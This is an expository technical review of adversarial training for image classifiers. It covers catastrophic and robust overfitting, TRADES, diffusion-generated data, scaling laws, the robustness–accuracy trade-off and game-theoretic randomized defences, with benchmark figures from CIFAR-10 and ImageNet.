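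On ImageNet, the three fast methods were almost equally robust at a budget of 2, with 43.3% to 43.5% accuracy under PGD. One-step training took 12 hours on four graphics cards, and the free method took 52 hours on the same machine. ATTA took 97 hours on a single card of the same type. At a budget of 4, the free method was slightly more robust than one-step training, with 31.1% accuracy compared with 30.2%.

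### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training worked only with the right settings. When Wong and colleagues increased the step size from 10 to 16, robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to 0.0%, while clean accuracy rose to 86.1%. Too many epochs or a different learning-rate schedule could have the same effect. The network first became fairly robust, then lost all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting.

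Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse in detail. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8. Around epoch 23, the test results changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
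| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

If the loss is linear within the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the clean image is almost unrelated to the gradients nearby, and a full-length step along its sign ends at an arbitrary point.

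The result is the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2017, in which the one-step attack no longer finds the harmful inputs. They had mostly examined networks after training, but the training curves show that the one-step attack can work very well until the collapse. Before epoch 23, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Some of the FGSM-trained networks that failed completely in Mądry's tests may therefore have been robust earlier in training.

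After the collapse, even fresh FGSM attacks rarely fool the network, so it trains on inputs nearly as easy as clean ones, and its clean accuracy improves.

### Why the one-step attack stops working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced catastrophic overfitting even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it output zero and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise activated nearly half of them, and the gradient then came from a largely different set of units. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the overfitting in deeper networks.

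Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because the network needs to see perturbations of every size within the budget, and FGSM from the clean image always moves each pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed this explanation. They trained with PGD but pushed every pixel to the edge of the budget at the end of the attack. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the network did not need the smaller perturbations.

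Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 10 and the gradient is positive. A pixel that starts at −8 ends at only 2, and only pixels that start at −2 or above reach 8. The expected squared length of the perturbation for an image with d pixel values is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

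where α is the step size. With α = 1.25ε, this corresponds to an average change of about 0.89ε per pixel, or 7.1 for a budget of 8. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the one-step attack works better.

If that is the reason, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. This is good evidence for the explanation at this budget.

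Shortening the perturbation only moves the collapse to larger budgets. The random start raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6 to 9, and at 10 robust accuracy was 0%. The free method and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets. The ImageNet results were less clear. Plain FGSM training did not collapse there at budgets of 2 and 4. At 6, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs and the plain version did not, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet experiments required too much computation to repeat with several random seeds.

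### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty for poor gradient alignment, called GradAlign. For each image, the trainer minimizes

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

where η is a new random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their size.

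GradAlign prevented the collapse in all the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, including those at budgets of 24 and 32 and a 200-epoch run. This is the strongest evidence that lost alignment is central to the failure, because the models stayed robust when alignment was preserved. At a budget of 8, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.1% for FGSM with a random start and 0.0% for plain FGSM.

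But the penalty contains gradients, so the trainer has to differentiate through them, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. Two-step PGD training needs only about 1.5 times as many gradient computations as FGSM training, and at this budget it reached 48.4%. GradAlign is more useful at larger budgets, where two-step training collapses. Combining the two prevented the collapse at a budget of 16.

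Researchers later sought the same effect with less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment penalty and kept only the noise, which they added to the image. N-FGSM, also from 2022, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget.

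*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty such methods with the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows a selection for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, with the average and standard deviation over three runs. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
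|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| Free | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

N-FGSM nearly matched GradAlign in a third of the time. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on nearby inputs. Both came within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the time. Pan and Yao conclude that fast methods can match or beat PGD training, but the claim that they beat it depends on comparing fast methods that used weight averaging with PGD training that did not. On CIFAR-10, every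 fast method scored below PGD with averaging.

Plain FGSM scored 37.3% here instead of 0% because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. NuAT was much less reliable on other data. On CIFAR-100 it scored 14.4%, while LIET scored 26.6% and PGD with weight averaging scored 26.9%.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

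Lost alignment explains why the attack fails, but not why training moves the weights into that state or why it never moves them back. Several recent papers address these questions.

*Cross-class features* are features that help a network recognize more than one class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses them during the collapse. Losing them could be a consequence of the collapse as easily as its cause.

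*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the one-step perturbation acts as a weak trigger that differs between classes. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016, where the network read the correct label from the attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also take their remedies from work on backdoors. They fine-tune or reinitialize the affected weights, or add a constraint against unusually large deviations in the weights.

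Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a network trained with plain FGSM every 100 batches to track them through the collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using the running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

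Pan then tested weights along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the one-step attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so minimizing that loss does little to correct the drift.

The measured path is informative, but the loss may be more sensitive than the 7.5% change suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. With his setting and the usual formula, the loss cannot fall below about 1.4, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change is a substantial part of that range. His theory also assumes that the drift is random and has no preferred direction, but he says this assumption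 fails for plain FGSM, the method he measured.

His remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. He applied it to a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, including the squared difference that Na and colleagues had used in 2017. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. The average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, almost the same as PGD with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

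Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. But he also tested the reset on a run known to collapse. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, saved the run with an accuracy of 49.99%, so the benefit seems to come from the averaged weights themselves. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

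### What to monitor, and what to do when it drops

The training loss, clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack can all look normal during the collapse. A trainer who uses a one-step attack therefore needs a separate PGD test on held-out images, at least once per epoch. A ten-step test on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient computations, roughly a tenth of the 98,000 or so that an epoch of one-step training takes on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images.

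Wong and colleagues used a check that takes less computation, a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. Testing on held-out images is safer because it can also reveal robust overfitting, a slower failure in which accuracy keeps rising on attacked training images but falls on attacked held-out ones. A weak attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy rose to 86% against a three-step attack while it collapsed against the ten-step attack.

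The clearest warning of collapse is a fall in PGD accuracy together with a rise in accuracy under the one-step attack. In Pan's healthy runs, PGD accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, while in the first bad epoch of each collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. His threshold of 8 points lies between these values, but other networks and datasets may need a different one. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset in time, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the network finished with 7.9%.

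The cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations gives some earlier warning between epochs. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Measuring it every 50 batches takes more computation but may be worthwhile in a long training run.

When PGD accuracy drops, the trainer has several options:

- **Stop and keep the best saved network.** This is the simplest remedy, but it can waste much of the run. Plain FGSM training with early stopping gave Wong and colleagues 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy, compared with 46.1% and 83.8% for a full run with a random start.
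- **Return to the averaged weights and continue.** The trainer should first check that the average is still robust under PGD. Before this test, the batch-normalization statistics need recomputing for the averaged weights, because with outdated statistics Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance.
- **Change the attack or the loss.** If the collapse returns after a reset, the same training will probably keep producing it. With no limit on resets, plain FGSM training triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. A smaller step, more starting noise, a penalty such as GradAlign or a multi-step attack is then a better choice.

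Even this monitoring can miss a collapse. One of Pan's unguarded runs kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images while its robustness on the test set disappeared. The finished network therefore still needs a stronger test, such as AutoAttack, on images not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.

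## From 2019: robust overfitting, more data and larger models

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8. The leading network on RobustBench in 2026 is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, which is a harder test. Most of this gain came from stopping training at the right time, adding millions of generated images and using larger networks. New training losses contributed less than their inventors first thought.

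### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES, which many of the best later networks use. They first split a network's error under attack into two parts. One is the share of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The other, the boundary error, is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for a permitted change to push them across. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images and had a boundary error of 41.5%, for a total error of 54.2% under PGD.

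TRADES has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and D is a measure of how much two such lists differ, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term is small when no permitted change to the image alters the network's output much, and β sets the weight of this term.

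Unlike Mądry's attack, the TRADES attack doesn't use the correct label. Mądry's attack changes the image to make the correct label as unlikely as possible, while the TRADES attack changes it to move the output as far as possible from the output on the clean image. This difference matters most for images that the network already gets wrong. If a network gives a clean picture of a cat a 40% probability of being a cat and 60% of being a dog, Mądry's attack lowers the 40% further, and the weight update then raises the probability of "cat" for the attacked image. The TRADES attack may move the probabilities in either direction, and its penalty only brings the clean and attacked outputs closer together, so only the first term of the loss trains the network to label the picture a cat.

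The search is still PGD, except that Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to the clean image before the first step. The noise is needed because the two outputs are identical at the clean image, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

The weight β directly controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8.

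| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A wider network with β = 6 reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.9% on clean images. In the same comparison, Mądry's network reached 47.0% under PGD and 87.3% on clean images, so TRADES seemed to improve robustness by almost ten points.

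### Robust overfitting

A year later, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that plain PGD training could do just as well if it was stopped earlier. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms test accuracy, so people usually train until the training loss stops falling. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Its accuracy on attacked test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept improving, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

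They found it on every dataset they tried. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 per pixel | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 per pixel | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 per pixel | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 per pixel | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the attack still works, but the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new images. Generating new attacks for every batch does not prevent this, because the attacks all start from the same 50,000 images.

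TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%. The 56.6% in the TRADES paper came from an earlier checkpoint. With early stopping, a similar wide network trained with plain PGD reached 57.7% under the same attack. Rice and colleagues conclude that PGD training with early stopping can match nearly all the gains that recent papers had credited to new algorithms. Those papers had in effect compared a new method at its best checkpoint with PGD training after it had overfitted.

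Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy is a form of cheating, though it made little difference here. When Rice and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, a smaller network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test accuracy.

They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on that smaller network, including penalising large weights, masking out a patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. After full training, no network exceeded 51.2% robust accuracy. Wider networks also overfitted, although their best checkpoints were more robust. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping alone. Combined with early stopping, the extra data raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

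### Generated training images

Suitable unlabelled photographs are not always available, but a generator can produce more images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. For CIFAR-10, they generated up to 50 million new images with a diffusion model trained only on the dataset's own training images. They then trained the classifier with the TRADES loss.

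Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, for example 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so training took no longer than before. The next table gives the accuracy of a wide network under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, after 400 epochs of training.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
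| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Training with 500,000 generated images nearly eliminated robust overfitting. More images helped this network only slightly when it trained for 400 epochs, but they made longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the accuracy of even the best checkpoint from 54.6% to 53.1%.

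It is a little surprising that this works, since the generator has seen only photographs that the classifier could have trained on directly. It probably works partly because the classifier can't memorize millions of variations. Wang and colleagues found that as they added generated images, accuracy on the training images fell while accuracy on test images rose. Image quality matters too. A million crude images, made in five denoising steps, gave 57.8%, and a million made in 20 steps gave 63.4%.

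The largest network, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% on clean images. The previous best results without outside data were 66.1% and 88.7%, from a network of the same design trained with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from also training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

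### How much larger networks can help

If data and network size both help, it is natural to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks to find out. The networks used to fit their scaling laws had between 6 million and 316 million weights and trained on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, one of their formulas for the test loss is

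$$\text{loss}(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains, however large the network and the dataset. Better generated images lower both B and E.

The fitted formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. With good generated images, N should grow roughly as the 0.48th power of the computation and D as the 0.52nd, so ten times the computation should go into a network about three times as large, trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it trained on. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and reached 71.6% under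 AutoAttack, about a point higher.

Training their best network took 500 million images, counting repeats, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network was 93.7% accurate on clean images and 73.7% accurate under AutoAttack. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, so at this scale real photographs add little once the generator has learned from them.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The 10³⁰ figure is at best a rough guide, because it is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude. The prediction also assumes the same kind of network and the same training method, and either could improve. The more secure finding is that small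 gains in robustness already require large increases in computation.

### Images that people misclassify too

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 images themselves and got about 64% right on average. If they also classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the limit that the formula predicts.

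Using a simple rule based on the four sets of answers, they judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attacked image no longer clearly showed the class in its label. In most of these, the object had become unrecognizable. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal in an image labeled "horse". No classifier can be expected to get invalid images right. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

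So a budget of 8 is sometimes large enough to change the content of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but how often is less certain. Three people from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. By the paper's figures, they also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack can't be responsible for their whole shortfall. The images they saw were also designed to fool a network rather than people. The agreement between the human score and the formula's limit may be partly a coincidence.

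### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

The table below shows progress on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Wang and colleagues collected the results for 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | PGD training with early stopping | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Larger network, no generated images | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 100 million images from an older diffusion model | 88.7% | 66.1% |
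| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the model in the last row was still first in the RobustBench ranking in July 2026. MeanSparse modifies a network's internal features after training, and here it was applied to a network of the same design as Bartoldson's best. The leading ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse. It is 78.80% accurate on clean images and 62.12% accurate under AutoAttack at a budget of 4. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better results may exist outside the ranking.

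Results are far lower without this much data and computation. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD and no extra images. It was 44.3% accurate under AutoAttack and 85.0% on clean images. Adding a small module that rescales the network's internal signals raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, which is one more reason to distrust improvements measured with PGD alone.

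Changes to network design may still improve robustness with little extra computation. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. They varied how sharply the function bends, measured by its largest second derivative, and found the highest robust accuracy when this was between 4 and 10. The networks of Wang's and Bartoldson's groups use a function called SiLU, whose largest second derivative is only 0.5. But Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, on much smaller networks, so it is not yet known whether a sharper bend would help the top-ranked networks.

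### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller Euclidean budget of 0.5, it was 3.5 points.

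The most robust CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 93.6%, which is less than two points below the 95.3% of a related but smaller ordinary network and 5.9 points below the best ordinary network of any design. The smaller gap probably understates the loss in accuracy, since the ordinary network did not have hundreds of millions of generated images to train on. Bunzel's matching is also approximate, as about half of the comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one.

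Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who called it inherent in 2019, and Pang and colleagues, who said in 2022 that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled under a proper definition. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first view with a simple example. Points lie on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always reach the next strip, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The more accurate classifier is therefore less robust, regardless of the amount of training data.

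In this example, though, the attacker moves each point to a place where the other label is correct, so the conflict comes from the rule that the label must stay the same throughout the budget. Real images may not be like this, since a picture of a cat rarely turns into a picture of a dog when each pixel changes by 3%. Bartoldson's 727 invalid images suggest that this does happen to about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker targets a very robust network. The trade-off exists for those images under the usual definition, but a definition that excluded invalid images would remove it. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case the network learns from some wrong labels.

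The experiments with extra data show that much of the loss was not inherent. In Wang's 400-epoch comparison, 50 million generated images raised the best clean accuracy from 84.6% to 91.2% and the best AutoAttack accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5%, with the same network design. Since both improved, the two goals are not strictly opposed. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also adds data, combining TRADES with unlabelled images for which an ordinary network provides the target outputs. The robust network learns to reproduce these outputs on both the clean and the attacked version of each image, so it imitates an accurate model.

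More data has reduced the trade-off without removing it. With a million generated images, raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 5 still lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Beyond 5, clean accuracy kept falling and robustness no longer improved. None of the 96 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary counterpart at a budget of 8 equalled that counterpart's clean accuracy, although one came within 0.11 points. So it remains unproven that the whole loss is an artefact of data and labels. The example with the strips doesn't prove the opposite either, because it has little bearing on images whose class stays clear under every perturbation within the budget.

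### Beyond the training budget

All the leading results above are for an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8 or 4. Robustness seems to hold within that limit against attacks not used in training, but there is no such assurance outside it. Zhang and colleagues trained with ten attack steps, and their network's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 56.4% when it was tested with 1,000 steps instead of 20.

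Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another, because the norms permit different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a budget of 8 lets the attacker change each of them by 0.031. Changing them all by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, well above the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. But an attacker with the Euclidean budget can change a single number by 0.5, which is 16 times the per-pixel limit, so neither set of permitted images contains the other. With a budget of 12 for the total change, the attacker can turn 12 numbers from 0 to 1. This helps explain why Scionis and colleagues measured only 4.7% accuracy under that budget for a network trained with a per-pixel limit. RobustBench therefore ranks networks separately for each norm, and the leader for the Euclidean budget, at 87.3%, is not the leader for the per-pixel one.

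Accuracy under attack falls at larger budgets even when the norm stays the same, as it did for Mądry's MNIST network. The ImageNet figure of 62.12% would be lower at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Zhang and colleagues test only bounded changes, so their experiments leave out rotations, shifts and deformations, which don't fit any of these budgets. Bunzel notes that AutoAttack accuracy may not predict performance on corrupted images or on data from a different source.

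*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures rather than slightly altered photographs. The classifiers had AutoAttack accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one calling a picture a lion and the other calling it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85–87% of the time. Each classifier, tested on the pictures made with it, predicted the answer 49–51% of the time, no better than chance.

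The average for the four had to be about 50% however good the models were, because whenever two classifiers disagreed, the person had to side with one of them. The experiment could have shown that one of the four agreed with people much more often than the rest, but it did not. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models had learned to keep their answers stable near ordinary photographs, but they still often classified unfamiliar pictures differently from people.

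## 2020–2024: the loop as a two-player game

In the usual training loop, the attacker and trainer take turns, on the assumption that this leads to a robust model. From 2020 on, several groups used game theory to ask whether this two-player game has an equilibrium and, if so, whether taking turns reaches it. Another group tried the loop on the board game Go, with a trained player on each side.

### Equilibrium and the order of moves

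A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In adversarial training, the attack would be the strongest one against the classifier, and the classifier would be the best one against that attack. The trainer could then stop regenerating attacks, because a new attack would do no more damage than the existing one.

Some games have no such point. Suppose the trainer can choose between two classifiers and the attacker between two attacks, with these made-up error rates:

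| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60% | 20% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 60% |

If the trainer picks A, the attacker answers with attack 1. The trainer then prefers B, the attacker switches to attack 2, and the trainer goes back to A. The order of moves also matters. If the trainer has to commit first, the error is 60%, and if the attacker has to commit first, it is 20%. In any game of this kind, moving second is at least as good as moving first:

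$$\max_{\text{attack}}\;\min_{\text{classifier}}\;\text{error} \;\le\; \min_{\text{classifier}}\;\max_{\text{attack}}\;\text{error}$$

A white-box attacker moves second, while an attacker who needs one attack to work on any unknown classifier effectively moves first.

The trainer can reduce the error below 60% by choosing at random. If each input goes to A or B with equal probability, both attacks give an error of 40%. This holds even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they don't know which classifier will handle the input. When both lists are finite, an equilibrium in random choices always exists, and linear programming can find it. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this for a table of known attacks and defences, so its solution does not cover attacks missing from the table.

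### Pinot's case for randomizing

In practice, there are too many possible classifiers and attacks to list. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a game with infinitely many of both in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They consider two classes and an attacker who can move each input by a limited distance.

Pinot and colleagues assume that the attacker incurs a small penalty for moving points, which excludes a trivial equilibrium. Without the penalty, an attacker facing two classes that form overlapping bell curves can push every point towards the boundary as far as the budget allows, and the best boundary stays in the middle. The penalty depends either on the share of points moved or on the average distance they move. Pinot and colleagues justify it by the attacker's limited resources and wish to avoid detection.

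With this penalty, the attacker moves only the points whose classification will change. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the classifier labels everything to the right of 0 positive, and the attacker can move a point by up to 1. The attacker moves positive points between 0 and 1 to just left of 0, and negative points between −1 and 0 to just right of it. The strip from 0 to 1 now contains only negative points, and the strip from −1 to 0 only positive ones. The trainer's best reply is to swap the labels of the two strips. But the new classifier misclassifies the points in those strips if they aren't moved, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that, under either kind of penalty, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other.

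They conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence. The theorem rules out a final state in which the attacks no longer need regenerating, but it does not determine how much damage the next attack will do. A classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error may still exist, and the min-max objective requires only that. In the table above, A and B both have the lowest worst-case error available to a fixed classifier, although neither is part of an equilibrium.

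Pinot and colleagues then prove that a random mixture can do better than any fixed classifier. They take a classifier, find the best attack on it, add a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack, and choose between the two at random for each input. The attacker can target either classifier, but an attack that fools only one of them works only part of the time. In a small illustrated example, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the original classifier. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, so 7 succeed. The mixture halves the chance of success for 6 of the old attacks and adds 3 new ones that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 succeed.

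On CIFAR-10, they trained one network with PGD and a second with ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks computed on the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. At a budget of 8, they measured 55% accuracy for the mixture under a 100-step PGD attack designed for it, compared with 42% for a single PGD-trained network. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network.

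The 55% is too high, as the paper's own figures show. Suppose the attacker targets only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single PGD-trained one, it gets 42% of the images right. Even if the second network got every image right, the mixture's average accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. The attack in the test was therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone, and a good attack on both networks could lower the accuracy much further.

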